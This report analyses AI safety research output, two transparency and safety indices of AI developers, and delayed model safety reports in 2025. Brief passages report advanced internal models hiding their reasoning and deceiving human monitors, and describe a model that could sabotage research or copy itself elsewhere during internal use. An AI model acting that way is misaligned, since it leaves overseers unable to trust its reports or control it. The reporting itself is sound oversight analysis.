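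*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek read the papers' titles and abstracts and classed 4.2% of the papers as safety research. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of that year's three conferences still to come. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 45 (about 2%) were on multi-agent safety.

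Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Together, these make up at most about a tenth of the total. The conference count leaves out preprints and blog posts, where companies publish much of their safety work. For example, it includes only five papers on model organisms, but Anthropic has published research of that kind on its alignment blog.

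The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which trained a model to find safety articles across the academic literature in English. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. Newer figures make it possible to estimate the share for 2019 to 2024. According to ETO's *AI safety*, a page of its Research Almanac, 11,829 safety articles had an American author, which was 21% of the total. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly 10% of all AI research. So:

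11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,000 safety articles

200,000 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 2,000,000 AI articles

56,000 ÷ 2,000,000 ≈ 3%

ETO deliberately used a very broad definition of safety, yet the share of papers it counts as safety research is lower than the share at the three conferences. This is probably because ETO divides by a vast number of papers, on topics from cancer scans to self-driving cars. Its list of the ten most prolific companies includes the car-parts maker Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to whom to ask about misaligned AI.

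The share of papers that count as safety research can depend on the definition used. Roughly half of the 9,439 papers that Strauss and colleagues collected would count if it were enough to contain one of their safety words, which included "evaluation" and "benchmarking". After a language model checked the papers against a written definition, the share was 12%.

People can also reasonably disagree about how to classify individual papers. Strauss and colleagues would count a study of how often chatbots invent court cases as safety and reliability research, but the conference count has a separate class for truthfulness. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines 69,290 papers from ten conferences, measures research on safety, ethics and race separately.

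### Why papers are a poor proxy for effort

The number of papers a company publishes on each risk is a poor measure of how much effort it puts into that risk, partly because one paper might take a single researcher a month and another might take a large team a year. The count also depends on whether it includes every paper the company's researchers worked on or only those they led. Google DeepMind's researchers appear on 107 of the conference safety papers but led only 42.

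Weighting papers by citations gives more credit to influential work, but a single error can distort the result. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions has about 13,000 citations, and Strauss and colleagues found that it was missing from their data. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total from 17,709 citations to more than 30,000. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which may have little to do with how much it reduces a risk.

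Some important work never becomes a paper, so a count of papers would miss it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving up its ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks in favour of more pragmatic methods. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how the team explained the change in two online articles that discussed the field's failures as well as its successes. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, as well as preprints. But the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the review is more useful for finding out who works on a topic than for measuring how much they do.

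Companies also publish some safety research because it helps them sell products. The clearest case is human feedback, the largest category in the count of 80 papers. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, but it also made chatbots far more helpful, so even a company that cared nothing about safety would have good reason to work on it. Interpretability papers can also help a company recruit talented researchers. These motives don't make the research less valuable, but they make a long list of papers weak evidence that a company would give up profit for safety.

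Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies leave an unusually large share of their robustness research unpublished to avoid helping attackers. The companies may therefore be doing much more on robustness than ten papers would suggest. Staff and budget figures would help settle such questions, but papers don't contain them.

### Company rules on publishing

Companies have also made it harder for their researchers to publish. In 2023 Google decided that its researchers could release AI papers only after the company had a chance to use the findings in its products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which cites the Washington Post. The article also reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in an interview that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, saying that sufficiently powerful AI would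 be too dangerous to share. OpenAI still gave some information to academic institutions to help them develop safeguards.

In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules for publishing research. The report was based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

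Some of the withheld work may bear directly on safety. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back findings that showed Google's models performing worse, and others that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that the new process tells researchers early on what they can publish, which saves wasted effort, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*.

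It is hard to tell how much difference the rules made. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's papers on generative AI between 2023 and 2024, which fits the scientists' account. But the number also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which Google's rules can't explain. There is also no public count of the delayed papers that concern safety.

Similar disputes have arisen over research by outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, in talks in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

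Sometimes the public learns about safety problems from staff instead. In November 2026, Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, they said the most advanced internal models increasingly hid their reasoning and gave deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back releases even when that was costly, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. News stories like this can warn people about a problem, but they don't give other researchers the methods and data needed to check the claim or look for the same behaviour in their own models.

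### What others lose

When a company doesn't publish its safety research, others may have to repeat it. In January 2026, *AI safety at the frontier*, a monthly review of new papers, compared two systems for detecting misuse, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Both start with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and takes little compute to run, and pass suspicious cases to a language model for a closer look.

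Anthropic and Google DeepMind reached much the same probe design, but each tested something the other had not. Anthropic's probes read every layer of the model and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's read a single layer and covered cyberattacks, where known methods of getting around safeguards still succeeded more than 1% of the time. Because both companies published, a third developer can start from the shared design and its known weaknesses instead of working them out again.

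Failed experiments are especially likely to go unpublished, because a company gains little by writing them up. Interpretability is the largest topic among the conference safety papers, with 657 papers, so many researchers had reason to care that one of the leading teams had lost confidence in its original approach. If the team had changed its approach without announcing it, others could have spent years on work that it already thought unpromising.

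A funder who saw that companies had published only ten papers on robustness might fund work that companies have already done in private. Another might see the many papers on human feedback and assume that the whole area has enough money, although Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour techniques that bring quick benefits over more speculative ones.

Delaney and colleagues think outside funding for safety evaluations is worthwhile no matter how much of this research companies do, because a company has an incentive to design tests that its own models will pass.

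## Two scorecards of AI developers

Companies choose what to include in their papers and annual reports, which makes developers hard to compare. Two indices make this easier by assessing every developer on the same questions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on whether information about them and their main models is public. (A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that people adapt to many tasks.) The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, grades developers on how responsibly they behave, using public documents, news reports and the developers' answers to a questionnaire.

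### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* in December 2025. It is the third edition and was still the latest in early December 2026. The team scores each developer on 100 questions, awarding one point for each satisfactory answer. Thirty-four questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 cover how people use it and what the developer does after release. Each question comes with notes on what would earn the point and an example of a good answer.

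The team asked 23 companies to answer the questions themselves, and seven agreed. They had four weeks, or up to six if they asked for more time. The team wrote the reports for another six companies after searching company websites, model reports, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent ran the same search separately. On average, it found something the people had missed on 13 questions per company and missed something they had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so the team checked its results before using them.

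Two team members each independently scored every answer and then discussed their disagreements. Each company received its draft scores, even if it hadn't taken part, and had a week to start responding. Many sent corrections or published more information. On average, companies revised their answers to 19 questions and gained nearly 10 points.

The first question, for example, asks how the developer acquires the data for its model. Anthropic didn't submit a report, so the team looked in the system card for Claude 4 and awarded the point for a passage there. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), quotes the passage, which lists public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by data-labelling services and contractors, data from users who had agreed to share it, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

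Outsiders still don't know who those third parties are. Only one of the 13 companies, IBM, answered a separate question about its five largest sources of licensed data. Anthropic earned 3 of the 12 points for data acquisition, and none of the 5 for the data's size, languages and other properties.

| Company | Score in 2025 | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
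| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

The top three sell mainly to other businesses, which may want to know what data a model was trained on before they build it into their products, whereas consumers rarely ask.

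### Why the average fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The questions, the companies and the way the team collected answers also changed between those years, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 questions as the first edition. In 2025 the team kept only nine, wrote 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from old ones, making several stricter. A developer used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even an incomplete one. Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. Some points became easier to earn, though. For example, a developer that trains on another company's computers can now get credit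 for saying that it doesn't know how much energy it used and naming the company that does.

The 2025 edition also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5. The other nine companies had also taken part in 2024, and their 2025 scores add up to 443:

443 ÷ 9 ≈ 49

Without the newcomers, the average would have fallen by about 9 points instead of 17. Even then, the companies would not be the same in both years, because five of the 14 from 2024 had dropped out.

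The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is just as hard to interpret. In 2023 the team searched for public information, but in 2024 it asked companies to write reports, and they published new information on about 17 questions each. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall. Meta wrote its own in both years.

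Facts that a company has stopped publishing are better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model, though the company still had the third-highest score.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, with evidence up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator, partly from other groups' work, such as the non-profit SaferAI's analysis of safety frameworks.

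Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A+ to F in each domain, weighting each indicator as they see fit. Not every expert grades every domain, so a grade can come from fewer than seven people. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domains to get an overall score, where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
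|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
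| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" means being prepared for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and serious incidents.

No company scored above a C+ overall, but some of the letter grades depend on tiny differences. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-, and xAI was 0.05 short of a D-.

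Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade for information sharing, the only domain Mistral didn't fail. Some of the grade's ten indicators are about publishing information, such as the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot. Others are about signing voluntary commitments, endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and taking positions on new laws. Only companies that also push for stronger safety and accountability standards can get an A.

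### What the questionnaire revealed

In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute emailed the companies a questionnaire about things they rarely publish. It has 34 questions, most of them multiple choice:

- 16 on whistleblowing, including what staff can report, to whom, and how the company protects them
- 6 on outside testing before release
- 3 on the use of new models inside the company
- 9 on safety practices, frameworks and teams

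Companies could skip questions, and the institute told them it would publish every answer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous questionnaire.

Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions by replying that nothing had changed since the previous year. Meta publishes only a summary of its whistleblowing policy, so its answers were more informative. It said it was developing a way for staff to report breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if they wished, and that reports would go to its chief AI officer and others.

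OpenAI's policy is public, but the questionnaire makes it easier to compare with the others. Anthropic and Meta said their policies cover misleading statements about AI to regulators or the public, while OpenAI left that box unticked. OpenAI said confidentiality clauses could limit what staff disclose publicly about safety, but not what they tell regulators.

OpenAI also gave the most important answer about internal use. It said that outside testers finished only after many teams inside the company had access to the model. Testing before release may therefore come too late to prevent harm inside the company. OpenAI wrote that a model with strong hacking skills and a tendency to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere could plausibly succeed in doing so during internal use. The institute's report describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order of these events, but the published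 answers show that a second company also disclosed it, answering "before".

Google DeepMind revealed that it had made what it called very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release. The model card did not mention them. OpenAI said it has no written policy of notifying the authorities if tests show that a model exceeds the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Companies were also asked in the questionnaire how many technical staff work on safety, and only Z.ai gave a number.

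The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it can't independently verify what companies tell it. Z.ai ticked all five boxes for emergency measures, including a recent live drill, a round-the-clock duty roster and the tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. In its report, the institute credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", probably at least partly because of those ticks.

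The published answers also contain mistakes. Google DeepMind's explanation of the changes to Gemini also appears under OpenAI's name, so anyone using the answers should check that each one fits the company it is attributed to.

### When a company publishes nothing

The transparency index gives a company no point when the team can't find the information. This is fair for an index of what is public, but a zero is weak evidence about what a company does. Only four of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested their model's risks before release and published the results at the time. Some of the other nine may have run good tests and kept the results private.

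Companies' silence is a bigger problem for the safety index, because its experts are supposed to judge what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute says it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It therefore chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and left out some important subjects, such as spending on protecting models from theft.

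DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published almost nothing about whistleblowing, and the experts differed in how they treated this. Some wrote that there was little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation either. All three companies got an F for governance. Those grades don't show that they treat whistleblowers worse than Meta, which got a D+ despite several reports that it had suppressed dissent.

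### Whether writing more raises the score

Companies can raise their transparency score by writing more, which the index is meant to encourage. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Some of this gap is probably because open companies are more willing to take part. Anthropic wrote no report but scored higher than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which did.

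Some of the extra writing is useful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that eight companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft, some of them because the index's team had asked. Other points are too easy to earn. A developer gets one for listing the risks it considered, and it can choose which risks to list. Nine companies got that point, but only five got the point for stating which safeguard addresses which risk.

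Each developer uses its own list, so outsiders can't combine the answers to tell who is working on a particular risk. None of the 137 indicators in the two indices is specifically about multi-agent risks. The closest is a question about which technical protocols for agents a model supports, and a company can answer it without having tested how agents behave together.

Paperwork can also raise a company's score in the safety index, though less reliably. Answering the questionnaire is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Some companies with no safety framework got a little credit for having signed safety commitments, even though one expert dismissed the commitments as generic.

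But the experts can also discount what a company writes. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. They also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier promises to pause development.

### How far the scorers agree

For the transparency index, the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. Part of that would happen by chance. The average draft score was about 31, and two people who each handed out 31 points at random would agree about 57% of the time:

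0.31² + 0.69² ≈ 0.57

(0.894 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.75

This second figure is a rough estimate of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is slightly higher than the 0.43 to 0.72 that Saeri and colleagues found between people who coded corporate documents. The search is probably less reliable than the scoring, since both scorers can agree that an answer is missing when it is on a web page nobody found. The AI agent's results show that this happened fairly often before the team added them.

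The Future of Life Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the experts agree. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that some gave an A and others an F. The published comments show some differences of emphasis. On risk assessment, for example, two experts singled out OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment.

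Small changes between editions are therefore hard to interpret. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but between the two, a new expert joined the panel and the institute added two indicators, on military use and on serious incidents. The institute could help by publishing the range of grades in each domain, without naming who gave which grade.

### Who runs the indices, and how companies respond

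The transparency index team has some ties to the companies and rules it studies. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the team, the scores were final by then, he had no further part in the project, and a colleague reviewed his work. That colleague, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the paper compares companies that signed the code with those that did not. The AI agent that searched for information about Anthropic ran on Anthropic's own model, Claude. These ties are less worrying because the team publishes the evidence and reasoning for its scores, so anyone can challenge a particular point.

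The Future of Life Institute openly aims to put reputational pressure on companies. It says it chose panelists with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest, and they volunteered their time. The panel consists of six academics and Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. It grades companies partly on whether they support such regulation, so someone who opposes new AI laws could reasonably object to that part of the grade.

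Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part in the transparency index. The team lists some of the companies' reasons without naming who gave them. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. The second reason is hard to accept because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

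Mistral came last in the safety index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify a model. The objection has some merit, because one indicator is whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model.

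But releasing weights doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a questionnaire, and Mistral did neither. It also did badly in the transparency index, where the five companies that had released the weights of their main model averaged 50 and the other eight averaged 35. (The Mistral model that the team scored was not open.)

### Why OpenAI does better in one index than the other

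Eight companies appear in both indices, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one company and Alibaba and Alibaba Cloud as another. Their rankings in the two indices are fairly similar, with a Spearman's rho of 0.79. The rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which scored 32 on transparency, close to OpenAI's 35, but came second to last in the safety index, where OpenAI came second.

They earned their transparency points in very different ways:

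| Subject | Points available | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired its training data | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Size and content of the training data | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Computing power and environmental effects | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Design of the model | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Risks | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards built into the model | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Safeguards for products and business users | 5 | 5 | 0 |

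In the first four rows, on how the company built the model, DeepSeek got 10 of the 30 points and OpenAI got 1. In the last four, on risks and safeguards, DeepSeek got 2 of 22 and OpenAI got 17. The safety index has no indicators on the content of training data or the computing power used for training, so OpenAI's secrecy about them does not lower its score. The index gives OpenAI credit for its outside testing and its rewards for people who report security flaws.

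The safety index also covers things that disclosure would not change. OpenAI got a C for current harms, and the experts mentioned a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. The transparency index's scoring has no deduction for such a case.

Some of the difference may be due to the passage of time. The transparency team scored OpenAI's o3, the company's main model in May 2025, while the safety experts had evidence up to June 2026, including answers about GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's grade is also based on less evidence, because the company didn't answer the questionnaire.

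## Models released before their safety reports, or without them

A model report is most useful on the day a model comes out, when customers are deciding whether to use it and attackers are starting to probe it. AI companies have promised such reports since 2023. But in 2025, Google and OpenAI each released an important model about three weeks before its report, and OpenAI released another with no report. Much of the argument that followed was about what counts as a release or a frontier model.

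### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Google and several other AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is a promise to publish a report for every significant new model that a company releases to the public. Each report should include:

- the safety tests the company ran, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to publish them
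- weaknesses that affect what people should use the model for
- the model's effects on society, such as bias
- the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit to release

The promise applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and it has no deadline.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) first appeared on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, contains several promises about openness:

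- Companies will publicly report what their models can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate.
- Under paragraph VII, they will be open about how they assess and limit risks, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted bodies, such as their home government.
- Under paragraph VIII, they will explain how, if at all, governments, academics and other outsiders help to assess the risks.

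The companies also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, but again set no deadline for publishing the results, so a company that publishes them three weeks after release has not clearly broken either set of commitments. Refusing to reveal whether a government tested a model is harder to defend, because paragraph VIII has no exception for commercial secrets.

### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

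Kavukcuoglu (2025), Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* on 25 March 2025. He described it as "experimental" and as part of Google's "most intelligent AI model". Developers and paying users of the Gemini app could use it that day. The announcement compares the model's scores in mathematics, science and coding with those of its rivals but doesn't mention safety, as the AI newsletter Transformer pointed out.

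| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released the model to developers and paying users | 0 |
| Shortly before 3 April | Google opened it to free users of the Gemini app | Under 9 |
| 16 April | Google published a first, short model report | 22 |
| 28 April | Google added results of tests for dangerous capabilities | 34 |
| 9 May | Google updated the report to cover a newer version of the model | 45 |
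| Late June | Google published a longer report | About 90 |
| 29 August | British parliamentarians complained in an open letter | 157 |

In early April, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government had tested the model.

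Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, gave a fuller explanation on 3 April. According to TIME, she said Google makes limited experimental releases, collects feedback, improves the model, and then publishes the report when the finished product comes out.

This explanation has two weaknesses. The release was hardly limited, because Google had just opened the model to hundreds of millions of free users. The model also didn't change before Google reported on it. The first report was for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which Google later said in a footnote was the experimental model of 25 March. So Google didn't need the three weeks to finish the model, though it may have needed them to write up its results.

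### What the first report left out

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that the company ran the tests in its safety framework, which cover severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. It gives no results for these tests and doesn't mention any outside testers.

The report does include five automated safety scores, but only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro broke Google's content rules in text was 3.6 percentage points lower, but a reader can't tell whether it fell from 50% to 46.4% or from 4% to 0.4%. Google listed the main safety limitations as refusing harmless requests and a "preachy" tone. One governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

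The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is much more informative. It has results for four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; and deceptive alignment, meaning a model that hides its real aims. In each area, Google defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without safeguards, and sets an alert threshold well below each level.

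Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, though it reached none of the critical levels. Google concluded that models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and said it was testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The public had been using the model for at least 34 days before Google disclosed this.

It is also unclear when Google ran these tests. In April it wrote that it had run its evaluations "prior to release". In May it removed those words and said that tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This may just be an editing change, but it leaves open the possibility that Google released the model before it had finished testing for dangerous capabilities.

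Some results changed too. For the same March model, the reported improvement in safety on questions about images shrank from 4.2 percentage points in the April report to 0.8 in May. Google said it had improved its tests, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

The May version mentions outside testers but doesn't name them. Google itself ran no open-ended tests on chemical risks, but the outside testers did cover chemistry. The section on chemical and other such weapons includes only Google's internal results and leaves out what the outside testers found.

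Even a complete report might have included little about multi-agent risks. Under the White House commitments, companies should test "the effects of system interaction and tool use", but none of Google's four areas covers how AI agents affect each other.

### What parliamentarians objected to, and how Google replied

The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the open letter, which 60 parliamentarians had signed when it came out. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, now lists 63. They accused the company of breaching paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments and asked it to:

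1. treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
2. publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
3. name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests

PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, makes a more careful case than the letter. It argues that the late report broke the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment, and that Google's silence about government testing explicitly broke paragraph VIII. That seems about right, although Google could reply that paragraph VIII doesn't clearly require a separate explanation for every model.

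Google denied breaking its promises. It said in a statement that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Google also named three other testers to TIME: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

But Google admitted to TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it. This didn't necessarily break the Seoul commitments, under which companies consider outside tests only "as appropriate". Google also didn't have to give the British government the details it kept from the public, because the commitments define a company's home government by where its headquarters are. Google's are in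 the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

### Other releases in 2025

| Model | When the company published a safety report | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days after release; dangerous-capability results after 34 | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 22 days after release | It had done rigorous safety testing |
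| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | OpenAI announced that it would not publish one | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Not by 29 August, according to TIME | TIME reports none |

Deep Research is a tool that searches the web and writes reports. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that, without safeguards, such models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

OpenAI's reason for not reporting on GPT-4.1 was that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The benchmark table in Google's May report supports this. It has scores for both o3 and GPT-4.1 on six tests, and o3 is ahead on all of them. On a set of hard science questions, for example, o3 scored 83% and GPT-4.1 scored 66%. (Google took most of its rivals' scores from the companies themselves.)

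But a weaker model isn't necessarily safer. GPT-4.1 could be worse than o3 at science and still be more likely to answer a dangerous question. A report on o3 can't show how likely GPT-4.1 is to answer one.

xAI released Grok 4 in July. It had signed the Seoul commitments, so it had promised to report publicly on its frontier models. TIME's statement that it had published nothing by the end of August needs some caution, since a company can post a model report on its website without announcing it.

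### Disputes over definitions

Under Google's use of "experimental", a company could put off its report for as long as it kept the label. The parliamentarians count a model as deployed once the public can use it. That definition is harder to abuse, and it would still allow real trials, such as a test with a few hundred invited users.

It is not always clear when an update counts as a new model. When Google released another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May, it repeated some of its cybersecurity tests and checked child safety, but relied on the March version's results for weapons, AI research and deception. That is defensible for a small update, since a full set of tests takes time. The new version was better at coding and slightly worse on most of the other benchmarks. It solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the main cybersecurity set, compared with 21 for the March version. Outsiders can judge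 whether partial testing was enough only because Google published the results for both versions.

The meaning of "frontier" matters most, because a model outside it needs no report. The White House text, which gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the current frontier, can be read in two ways. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, GPT-4.1 probably needed a report, because it was almost certainly more powerful than GPT-4. If the frontier moves as companies release better models, GPT-4.1 did not need one. The Seoul definition is wider in one respect, since it also includes models that match the most advanced ones.

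Lawmakers have chosen a more measurable test, the number of calculations a developer used to train the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law. This test leaves less room for argument about which model is better, but many developers don't disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders often can't check whether a model exceeds the threshold.

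### Reports in 2026

Google now publishes reports even for minor releases. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists separate reports for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and for smaller models that handle images or audio. California law also now requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a model.

It is hard to find out whether a report was available on the day its model was released. Google's list shows only when each report was last updated (18 November 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro and 19 February 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro), so the original date disappears when Google revises a report. PauseAI had to use archived web pages to reconstruct what Google had published in April 2025. Companies could easily solve this by showing the date of first publication and keeping old versions online.

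A report that comes out on time may still be of little use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had something on safety. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no details of the test behind the warning, how the model had failed, or what kind of attack made it less safe. Chae and colleagues don't say how many of the sections were like this.

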